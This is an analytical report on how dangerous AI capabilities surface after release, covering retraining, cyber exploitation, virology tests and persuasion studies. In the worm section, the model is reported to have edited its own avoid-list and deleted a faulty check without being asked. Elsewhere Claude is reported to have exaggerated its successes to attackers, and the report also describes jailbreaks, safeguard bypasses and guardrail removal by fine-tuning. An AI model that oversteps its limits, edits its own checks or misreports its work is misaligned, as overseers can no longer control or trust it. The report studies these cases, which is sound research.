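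Other abilities need knowledge that the model lacks. The filtered protein models recovered fully only after training on the missing viral proteins, and Evo 2 had trouble with a genus of viruses when its new training data covered only other genera. In these cases the person who retrains the model supplies knowledge essential to the ability, although the original model still saves them most of the work.

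Retraining a model with enough new data and computing power effectively produces a new model, because the original contributes so little to the result. None of the retraining experiments came close to this. However, building specialized tools from scratch may be getting cheaper. *ReproBAIT* (2026) had AI coding agents try to rebuild three biological AI tools, at an average cost of about $21 per attempt. A working copy could cost far more if most attempts fail.

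How much retraining adds to a released model's capabilities depends less on the attacker's budget than on whether the model has a dormant ability to bring out or the attacker has data the model lacks. Fine-tuning that brings out a dormant ability is cheap, and so was supplying the protein models with data on entire families of viruses. OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars, but its retraining added almost nothing to the model's cybersecurity ability.

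Skill is an unreliable measure too, because the amount an attacker needs keeps changing. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* treats AI coding agents as a way for less skilled people to retrain biological models. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once an agent can do the engineering, a safeguard mainly adds to the attacker's costs. Researchers usually measure such safeguards by the number of training steps they withstand, the essay notes, but this measure omits the skill and data an attacker needs.

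The content of the retraining data is a better guide to whether an ability was dormant or supplied. A tester can retrain one copy of the model on unrelated material and another on material about the dangerous subject, then compare them. If the first copy shows the ability, the original model already had it. If only the second does, the new data probably supplied it, although a small amount of relevant data can also bring out a dormant ability. The protein results suggest that an ability will often be partly dormant and partly supplied. The information measure that Donoway and colleagues propose would express the proportions more exactly. For a new model, the natural measure is the amount of retraining as a share of the original training, but no experiment has shown what share separates a dormant ability from a supplied one.

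The comparison also helps in judging whether a finding was unexpected. A developer can look for dormant abilities before release with inexpensive retraining. It can also foresee many supplied abilities if it knows what data it left out and those data are public. Evo 2's developers knew which viruses they had excluded, so some recovery after training on those viruses should not have surprised them. It was much harder to predict how much ability would return and how well it would carry over to other viruses.

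### What changes when the weights are public

When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, the company that runs it can inspect the training data, test the result and switch it off. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that closed models are still vulnerable, because researchers used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to remove the guardrails from GPT-3.5 Turbo. But OpenAI still had a record of what its customers did.

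The developer of an open-weight model has no such record. It cannot see what people do with their copies and, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress, it cannot recall them. Hidden marks in the parameters may help trace a copy, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that fine-tuning and other changes can weaken or erase them. The developer may also be among the last to hear of a dangerous capability. Suppose a university laboratory downloads a model, retrains it on its own data and posts the result online, where a security company tests it and finds one. Neither the laboratory nor the company has any dealings with the original developer.

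It is also unclear who developed the model that the security company tested, because the original developer supplied most of its parameters and the laboratory made the last adjustments. Merging the parameters of two models complicates the question further, because the result has at least two original developers. Distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an old one, also complicates it, because the new model may contain none of the old parameters.

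The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much danger the modification adds. This is a problem for any rule that would treat people as a model's developer once they use more than a certain amount of computing to modify it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that removing guardrails takes so little computing that it would fall below any threshold for a significant modification. A hospital that used a lot of computing to adapt the same model to read X-rays might well exceed the threshold.

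Technically, it would make more sense to ask whose contribution the dangerous ability depends on. A dormant ability came from the original developer's training, even if someone else brought it out, but if the ability depends on new data, whoever supplied that data is responsible for an essential part of it. Legislators writing bills that place duties on people who fine-tune models must still decide who should have to report the ability. The laboratory or the security company would know about it first, but the original developer holds the unpublished test records that could show whether it was unexpected.

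## Cyber capabilities found by outside researchers and in use

Outside researchers can test a model's hacking skills more easily than most other dangerous capabilities, because they can build their own practice targets and clearly see whether an attack succeeds. They have published several striking results since 2024. Their experiments usually aren't fully controlled comparisons, and it is often hard to tell whether a result went beyond what the developer had already reported.

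Newer models have since overtaken most of the models in these cases. According to Epoch AI, results on five sets of cyber tests showed by the summer of 2026 that the best models could find weaknesses in real software and write attacks that exploit them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could both consistently take over a company network that AISI had simulated. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, during a test.

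### GPT-4 and known software flaws

OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 stated that the model could explain some software flaws and help write deceptive emails. But according to the card, GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for exploiting flaws and was worse than those tools at finding new flaws.

About a year later, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu et al., 2024) reported results that seemed to contradict this. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that the owner of a particular system has not yet repaired. The researchers collected 15 of them, mostly in open-source web software, and rebuilt the vulnerable systems in isolation. Their agent, which was only 91 lines of code, gave the model a browser, a command line, web search and a way to write and run programs. The prompt encouraged the model to be creative and not give up.

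Given the published description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 within five attempts, the 87% reported in the paper's abstract. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one flaw (7%), though it identified five. An attempt cost $3.52 on average, so each success cost about $8.80. The researchers roughly estimated that a human expert's time would cost $25.

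In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) objected that the agent could have looked up the answers. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most only a few lines long, and the official US vulnerability database linked to them. When he gave GPT-4 one of the descriptions but no web access, it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. He concluded that GPT-4 had acted as an intelligent scanner that combined other people's work. He couldn't confirm this because the researchers had not released their prompts, code or the model's outputs.

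Others doubted that the agent was autonomous. In an interview with Gregory (2024) for IBM, Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology described language models as a co-pilot for hacking that still needed human instruction.

Fang and colleagues point out that 11 of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that the agent exploited nine of these. This is good evidence that the model had not memorized the attacks, but it does not answer Rohlf, since an agent with web search could look them up. Running the agent with the descriptions but without web search would test whether it worked out the attacks itself or found them online. If Rohlf is right, the agent added little for anyone who could use a search engine, though it could still repeat the work cheaply on many targets.

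The result is in tension with OpenAI's statement in the system card but doesn't refute it. The researchers give November 2023 as the end of their model's knowledge, so they must have tested a later version of GPT-4 than the one OpenAI described in March 2023. They also ran two common vulnerability scanners, which scored zero, but these tools can't carry out attacks on their own, and several of the flaws were outside the scanners' scope. US law at the time did not require outside researchers to report such a result to an authority.

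Later agents relied less on published descriptions. In *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Bruce Schneier pointed to a paper in which teams of agents exploited real flaws they had not been told about. In 2026, Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model on 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model wrote eight working exploits on its own. Writing exploits used to be slow. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit.

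### o3 and an unknown flaw in Linux

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it judged the model below its "High" risk level in cybersecurity. The company reserved that level for models that could remove a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of important flaws.

A month later, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) reported that o3 had found a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Heelan, a security researcher, had been examining the part of Linux that shares files over a network. He had already found another flaw there by hand and wanted to see whether o3 could find it too. He gave o3 no scaffold or tools. He sent the model about 3,300 lines of code, told it what type of flaw to look for, explained how the software worked and asked it to avoid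 false alarms.

In 100 runs, o3 found the known flaw eight times, reported no flaw 66 times, and raised 28 false alarms, by Heelan's count. These figures add up to 102, so either one is slightly off or some runs produced more than one report. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code and ran it another 100 times. It found the known flaw only once, but in the other reports Heelan noticed a similar flaw that he had not known about. He does not say how many runs found it, but he puts the ratio of real findings to noise at about 1 to 50. From the new report, he also realized that his proposed repair for the first flaw was inadequate.

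A reader of Heelan's post objected that the new flaw closely resembled the one he was using as a test, and that Heelan himself had really discovered it by sorting through the false alarms. Heelan replied that a tool that is wrong 99% of the time can still be useful if there is some way to check its output. In this case, he checked the output himself, and he had also chosen the code and the type of flaw. His result is therefore good evidence that o3 could help an expert, but little evidence of what a novice could have done with it.

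A pre-release test with only a few attempts could easily have missed an ability that appeared so rarely. But Heelan's discovery did not contradict OpenAI's assessment, because finding one flaw with a lot of expert help is far from automating the discovery and exploitation of important flaws.

The flaw went through a well-established reporting channel. It has an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a fix is available. But this channel is for software faults, and what Heelan had learned about o3 was not a fault. OpenAI could not have issued a patch for it, and there was no equivalent catalogue to record it.

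### An espionage campaign that used Claude

A developer can also discover its model's capabilities by watching how customers use it. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed the Chinese state sponsored. Anthropic's safety policy at the time committed it to keep assessing its models' cyber abilities but set no formal threshold for them.

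*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main claims, including that attackers jailbroke Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it to carry out 80% to 90% of the operations. By this account, the agent examined the targets, wrote attack code, and stole passwords and data, and people had to step in at only four to six important decisions per campaign. According to Anthropic, the attackers targeted about 30 organizations and succeeded against a small number of them.

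Security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces they needed to check its account, such as network addresses and samples of malicious code. The 80% to 90% figure is also hard to interpret because it measures how much of the work Claude did rather than how difficult the work was, and the attackers relied mostly on widely available hacking tools. Anthropic reported that Claude's output exaggerated its successes and sometimes included passwords that did not work.

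Controlled tests from the same period found weaker capabilities. Guan and colleagues cite evaluations in which leading models solved about half of the easy hacking challenges but failed the moderate and difficult ones. In a July 2025 assessment of 17 models, none completed an attack from start to finish against up-to-date defenses. These results don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's account, because the attackers could choose among many targets, most of their attempts failed, and people made the most important decisions.

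Anthropic banned the accounts, warned affected organizations and worked with the authorities. The campaign had real victims, so it was an incident in the ordinary sense, whether or not Claude's abilities were a surprise. It is difficult to judge whether they were, because without a threshold or a comparable test result, there was no clear prediction to compare them with. The evidence is also limited because outsiders could not see the conversations in which Claude did the work and had to rely on Anthropic's description of them.

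### A worm that runs on a public model

A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks exploit. In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, mostly from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, reported building a worm that used a language model to examine each machine and work out how to attack it.

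The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on one advanced chip. When it infected a machine with such a chip, it installed a copy of the model there, and weaker infected machines sent their requests to that copy. The attacker therefore did not have to pay for computing, and no AI company could cut off access to the model.

The researchers tested the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took control of 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The paper gives the share of machines it controlled as 73.8%, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats that figure. It appears to come from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 flaws identified instead of by the 33 machines.

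The worm's attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded 44% of the time. When an attempt failed, the worm had usually identified the flaw and chosen a suitable technique, but its attack code was faulty. Different copies of the worm kept trying the same machines, which made up for many of these errors. The worm also read published information about three flaws that had become public after the model's training, and exploited them in 41 of 67 attempts.

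The conditions favored the worm. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw and could be reached from every other machine, and the network had no antivirus software or active firewall. The researchers also gave the worm special tools for copying itself, because the model kept making mistakes when it tried to do this unaided. Even then, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, much longer than a traditional worm would take. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* calls every online device a potential target, which goes well beyond what the experiment showed.

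Security practitioners disagreed about how soon such a worm might appear outside the laboratory. Trevor Horwitz of TrustNet told TechTarget that real networks are messy and have security tools, which would make it harder for a worm to spread. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security thought it safe to presume that attackers were already working on the same idea.

Guan and colleagues present their result as a challenge to earlier evaluations, including OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, in which the models failed on practice networks when given no hints. They argue that small models can already reason well enough to attack a network and mainly lack information, which a good scaffold can provide. This is plausible, but the two studies used different targets and may have used different models, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the scaffold. The worm's scaffold also gave the model guidance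 on hacking techniques, which was similar in effect to the hints in OpenAI's test.

*Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the researchers withheld the model's name and other operational details. This makes the worm harder to copy, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the result went beyond what the model's developer had reported from its own tests.

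Help Net Security reports that, without being asked, the worm rewrote a list in its own code of network addresses it was supposed to avoid. It also deleted a faulty check that was stopping new copies from starting on some machines. These actions are worrying because they are evidence about the model's propensities as well as its abilities. The outer barriers around the test network held.

The researchers told several Canadian government bodies about the threat before publishing, although nobody had been harmed. They also consulted their university, removed details from the paper and began to arrange access for vetted researchers. A reporting system for capability findings would be meant to produce this kind of early warning, but here it depended on the researchers' own judgment about whom to tell. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) use the study to argue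 that reporting should cover the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy AI.

### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and suspended it three days later. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a US government export control directive required the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

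Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the incident to a safeguard failure. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards to keep the public from using that ability. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around them. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

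Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the Amazon report did not reveal a new capability, because older models could already do what it showed. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in reaching this conclusion. It reports that government testers agreed that its safeguards were very strong, but their agreement does not address what the bypass revealed about the model. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks in future.

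### The cases side by side

| Case | Developer's earlier position | Result | Main doubt | Developer's response | Authority informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agents, Fang and colleagues | No better than existing tools at exploiting flaws | 13 of 15 known flaws with descriptions, 1 of 15 without | Public exploits existed for 11 | None known | None known |
| o3 and Linux, Heelan | Below "High" in cybersecurity | One new flaw, with about 50 parts noise to one part signal | An expert guided the search and sorted the reports | None known | None known |
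| GTG-1002 | No formal cyber threshold | Claude did 80–90% of the operations | Outsiders could not check the account | Banned accounts and warned targets | Yes, by Anthropic |
| Worm, Guan and colleagues | Unknown, because the model is unnamed | Copied itself to 20.4 of 33 machines on average | The network had no active defenses | None known | Yes, Canadian government bodies |
| Fable 5, Anthropic | Strong cyber abilities behind safeguards | A bypass of the safeguards | Weaker models could do the same | New filter | The US government learned of the report and imposed controls |

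## Biological, chemical and other capabilities found by researchers and users

Researchers cannot responsibly have people try to make a biological weapon to test whether a model helps them, so they use substitutes such as exam questions and harmless experiments. The results are harder to interpret than a successful attack on a practice network. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the review by Bengio and colleagues, much of the key evidence about biological weapons is also confidential.

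### A GPT-4 system that ran chemistry experiments

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the model's chemistry capabilities in some detail. Specialist testers found that it could shorten research on weapons-related questions, sometimes by several hours compared with a search engine. It could also modify some compounds already described online, but the testers couldn't get it to design new ones, and its longer answers were more likely to contain errors. One tester connected the model to tools for searching the literature, planning a synthesis and checking a supplier's catalogue, and used them to find purchasable alternatives to a harmless leukemia drug. OpenAI warned that the same method could work for dangerous compounds.

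Four weeks after the release, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described a system that could also carry out experiments. GPT-4 planned the experiments, and the scaffold let it search the web, read equipment manuals, run code and control a robot that measures out liquids. In the hardest test, the researchers supplied a set of chemicals and asked for two standard reactions. The system looked up the conditions, chose the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's instructions. It got the name of one piece of equipment wrong and corrected it after consulting the manual. GPT-4 could not have memorized how to use this equipment, because it came out after the model's training data ended. Chemical analysis confirmed that both reactions had produced the intended substances.

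People had prepared the chemicals and set up the robot, so the system was less independent than the word "autonomous" in the paper's title suggests. The system's choice of ingredients varied from run to run, and its plan for making the sweetener aspartame contained an error. The paper describes a successful experiment but gives no success rate over many attempts.

The researchers also asked the system to make 11 controlled drugs and chemical weapons. It went ahead with planning for four of them and refused the other seven, five of them only after it had searched the web. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the researchers could not know whether they would have worked, and this part of the study is mainly evidence about GPT-4's safeguards.

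Boiko and colleagues withheld their code, data and prompts for safety reasons, and called on OpenAI and other developers to strengthen their safeguards. Running a physical experiment went beyond anything OpenAI had reported. But OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 with chemistry tools and warned of the danger, so it is unlikely to have been surprised that someone built a better set of tools.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

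The best-known biological finding came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and others published in April 2025. The team, which included researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with virologists to write very difficult practical questions that a search engine can't answer. A typical question describes an experiment and what went wrong, then asks for the most likely cause. According to SecureBio, the test has 322 questions covering basic knowledge, the interpretation of images, and tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists learn in the laboratory or from colleagues.

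In *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Chow reported for TIME that PhD-level virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. According to eWeek, however, the human group included people still working on their doctorates.

The test measures advice, but a novice attacker who receives a correct diagnosis would still have to understand it, obtain the materials and do the work by hand. The score therefore doesn't measure uplift, which is why researchers have since run a laboratory trial with novices. But the result did weaken the reassuring argument that models lack practical knowledge. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Chow that this was true of earlier models, which had plenty of theoretical knowledge, but that it was now changing.

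### What OpenAI already knew

About a week before Chow's article, OpenAI (2025) reported in its system card for o3 that it had tested its models on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, probably another version of the same set. Every model scored above the human average of 40%, including the older GPT-4o. The scores aren't comparable with those in the published study, because OpenAI's models chose a single answer from a list. The much higher human average also suggests that OpenAI's version was easier.

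OpenAI had been running these questions for months. Its *o1 System Card* (2024) reported a score of 59% for o1, 18 points above GPT-4o, but no human score for comparison. In February 2025, its *Deep research System Card* reported a score of up to 62% for a system that browses the web and writes reports, and added that all the models beat the average human. Chow reports that the team behind the published test had also sent its results to the major AI companies months earlier.

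The finding was therefore new to the public but not to OpenAI. If "unexpected" means a capability surprised the developer, o3's virology score wouldn't count, even though it alarmed public health specialists. If it means the developer's published record did not show the capability, the answer depends on how much the record explained. A reader of the o1 card in December 2024 would have seen the 59% but could not have known that it was above the human average.

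*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, identifies a similar gap in the card for o1-preview, an earlier version of o1. The final model scored 81% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory skills, but the card did not mention that human experts with access to Google had scored about 79%. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi made the more basic objection that much of the o1 card described tests of something other than the final o1. An outsider who found a new ability in o1 would then have trouble showing that it exceeded the card's results, because those results might belong to a different version.

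After the virology results came out, OpenAI told Chow that it had released o3 with new safeguards, which had flagged and blocked 98.7% of unsafe conversations about biology in a thousand-hour test. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* later described a policy of giving the general public high-level explanations while withholding detailed help with laboratory problems, the kind of help that the Virology Capabilities Test measures. In a published risk framework, xAI acknowledged the research and promised safeguards for future models. Anthropic included results from the test in its system cards, and Google declined to comment to TIME.

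### Whether models already raised the risk of biological weapons

OpenAI rated o3 below its "High" level for biology, the threshold for meaningful help to novices. It based that rating on other tests as well as the virology questions, and o3's results on those were less alarming. On open-ended questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols, every version of o3 scored below the 54% that experts achieved by consensus. Only one version, which could browse the web and did not refuse requests, reached the median expert's 42%. OpenAI concluded that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat and that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

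Roger Brent and T. Greg McKelvey Jr. took a firmer position in a 2025 paper for RAND, a US research organization, titled "Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk" (cited in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, 2025). But the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology found that, as of late 2024, models did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond that posed by information already online, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

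These claims are based on different standards. A model that saves a trained biologist a few weeks increases the risk of a biological weapon, but it remains below OpenAI's "High" level if it doesn't help novices. Brent and McKelvey's conclusion is therefore compatible with OpenAI's rating of o3. Their conclusion is harder to reconcile with the commission's view, although some of that difference may be due to newer models.

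This makes a company's rating a poor baseline by itself. If researchers showed that o3 saves experts time, they would confirm OpenAI's assessment, even if a newspaper described the result as proof that the model makes biological weapons more likely. To contradict the rating, they would have to show that the model helps novices.

### Photographs and their locations

In April 2025, soon after o3 came out, users discovered that it could work out where photographs had been taken. This could help a journalist check a picture or a stalker find someone's home.

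Users could find locations from images with o3 as released, without a new scaffold or retraining. According to OpenAI's system card, the model could crop and transform images and search the web while it reasoned, and finding a location is a natural use of those abilities. OpenAI's tests of image safety covered sexual and self-harm content, and outside testers also looked for unsafe responses to images. The tests closest to finding a location measured how reliably the model refused to identify people in photographs or to make unfounded guesses about them, such as their jobs. On the harder attempts to make it identify people, o3 scored 0.95 out of 1. Even for this closely related privacy risk, the card reported how well the safeguard worked but not how well the model could identify people.

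OpenAI warned that new kinds of prompting, fine-tuning, scaffolds or interactions could bring out behavior that its tests had missed. The warning is broad enough to cover almost any later discovery, so it doesn't help determine whether a particular one was unexpected. The company's risk levels didn't apply either, because OpenAI tracked severe risks only in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. The ability to find someone's home from a photograph is a real danger to individuals, but it belongs to none of these categories, and its discovery didn't contradict anything in OpenAI's record.

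### AI that persuades better than experts

OpenAI once tracked persuasion as a risk. In 2023, its testers thought that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. In later system cards, the company rated each model for persuasion.

The o1 card of December 2024 rated the model "Medium". For one test, OpenAI took posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human judges rated the persuasiveness of replies from models and forum users. A reply by o1 or GPT-4o had roughly an 80% to 90% chance of being rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI saw no clear superhuman performance, which it defined as above the 95th percentile, and concluded that o1 did not outperform top human writers.

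In February 2025, OpenAI rated its deep research system "Medium" for persuasion as well, but said it was reconsidering its approach. It argued that real campaigns depend on distribution and repeated exposure, not only on the ability to write persuasive text. Two months later, the framework it used for o3 no longer tracked persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared six models from four developers with several groups of human persuaders. The researchers first released the study in June 2026 and later added a follow-up from September. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four preregistered experiments, whose plans the researchers recorded in advance.

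In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the results in percentage points, with the human effects measured against the control group.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
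|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and earned more if they did well against the AI. Forty-three of them returned for coaching, in which they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

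The models' advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. The average AI reply contained 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. Under these limits, it also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, so false claims appear to have helped too.

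In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes talking to a stranger, and few political campaigns can expect that much attention.

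It is hard to judge whether this finding was unexpected. The study included GPT-4o, for which OpenAI had published a persuasion score, but that score was based on judges' ratings of single replies, not on changes of opinion after a conversation. The study also included GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released after the framework had dropped its persuasion threshold. Other research had given some warning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which models had already proved more persuasive than paid human persuaders and political consultants.

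The follow-up gives some support to OpenAI's reason for reconsidering its tests. If one conversation has little effect after several months, the danger depends largely on how often people talk to a persuasive AI. But this is a better argument for adding tests of repeated contact than for dropping the category. Without the category, a large increase in a model's persuasiveness would not affect its official risk rating.

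### Why published cases are a biased sample

A single success can disprove the claim that a model can't do something, but it doesn't show how often the model fails. People who post a photograph that o3 located correctly have little reason to post the ones it got wrong. Researchers have a similar incentive, since a team that fails to make a model do something dangerous has much less to publish than one that succeeds.

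Suppose 20 teams each test a harmless model for a different dangerous ability, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. There is a 64% chance that at least one team will get an alarming result. If only the teams with alarming results publish, readers will think the model is dangerous.

Secrecy can create the opposite bias. Boiko and colleagues published their findings but withheld the details, and someone who found a more dangerous capability might tell only the developer or a government. Published cases may therefore exaggerate how reliably models do alarming things while leaving out the worst discoveries. Researchers and users also pay more attention to some models than to others. The chemistry, virology and photograph cases all involved OpenAI's models, probably more because those models were widely used than because OpenAI tested them poorly.

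Preregistration reduces the bias toward successes because it commits researchers to their questions before they know the answers. Hackenburg and colleagues reported the tie with the coached debaters as well as the AI's victories. Running the same test on every new model and publishing every score also reduces the bias. SecureBio now does this for some models before their release, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model a score of about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test without OpenAI's Codex scaffold. A much higher score from a user under the same conditions would be good evidence of an unexpected capability.

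## Checking whether a claimed discovery is real

A claim that a model has a new dangerous ability usually rests on one result from one set of conditions. Before treating it as a capability finding, an outsider needs to know which version of the model produced the result, with what scaffold and in how many attempts. They also need to know whether the model could have looked up the answers, how much people helped it, how success was judged, and whether a search engine or an older model could have done just as well. Several widely reported claims since 2023 have failed at least one of these checks.

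### Two versions of the same model

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Skeptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many of the same tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes part of this disagreement to confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early internal version, which performed very close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. On an index that combines about 15 cyber tests, it was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

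Several of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the two models, because both scored close to the maximum. The skeptics had reported their results correctly, but those results provided little information about the model that Anthropic's partners were using.

### Answers that already existed

In June 2023, a paper claimed that GPT-4, with suitable prompts, could correctly answer every question in a test drawn from mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science courses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three MIT students found in the published data that some prompts contained worked examples almost identical to the question. GPT-4 had also graded its own answers against the official ones, and the system kept trying new prompts until GPT-4 marked an answer correct. The researchers withdrew the paper.

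A model may also have found an existing answer on the internet. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, explained that he marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. This was a useful literature search, but not evidence that the model could do new mathematics. Rohlf raised a similar objection to the GPT-4 hacking agent, because public attack code existed for most of the flaws it exploited.

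Finding an obscure paper can still help someone who wants to cause harm. But it is a different ability from working out the answer, and it may need a different remedy, because retraining the model can't remove a published paper.

The origin of the evidence also needs checking. In August 2025, the security company ESET reported what it believed was the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. It turned out to be a prototype written by researchers at New York University. The program did use a language model to generate attack code, so it was still evidence that a model could do this in a laboratory, but not that criminals were using one this way.

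### How much help the small models had

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, published in April 2026 shortly after the Mythos announcement, challenged the idea that Mythos Preview was special. Its author, Fort, founded AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding software flaws. He reported that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis. All eight models he tried recognized a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased, and the cheapest cost 11 cents per million tokens. One small model also worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

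If public models could already do what Mythos Preview did, its release would add little danger. The Decoder headlined its story *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, and *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, said AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples.

Fort tested the models on a narrower task than Mythos Preview's. Mythos Preview had searched whole codebases for flaws nobody had pointed out, while Fort gave the models only the function that contained each flaw, explained its context, and often hinted at what to consider. He acknowledged in the same post that his results were an upper limit on what the models would achieve unaided, and that he had not tested whether they could build a working attack with tools.

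Fort's original test also had a weakness in its grading, because a model that called every piece of code dangerous would have got a perfect score. A reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. All six found the flaw in the faulty version every time, but three also reported a flaw in the repaired version every time, and only one model was right in all six of its runs.

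Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning tools, repeated the experiment with fewer hints. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports eight runs for each of five models, most of which Fort had not tested. When the models received the whole file, none found either flaw reliably. GPT-5.4 did best on the FreeBSD file, with two partly correct answers in eight runs. When they received only the relevant function, three leading commercial models identified the FreeBSD flaw in all eight runs. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the relevant code within the file. Semgrep's grading also had a problem, because an answer that concluded the code was safe earned full marks for containing all the right keywords.

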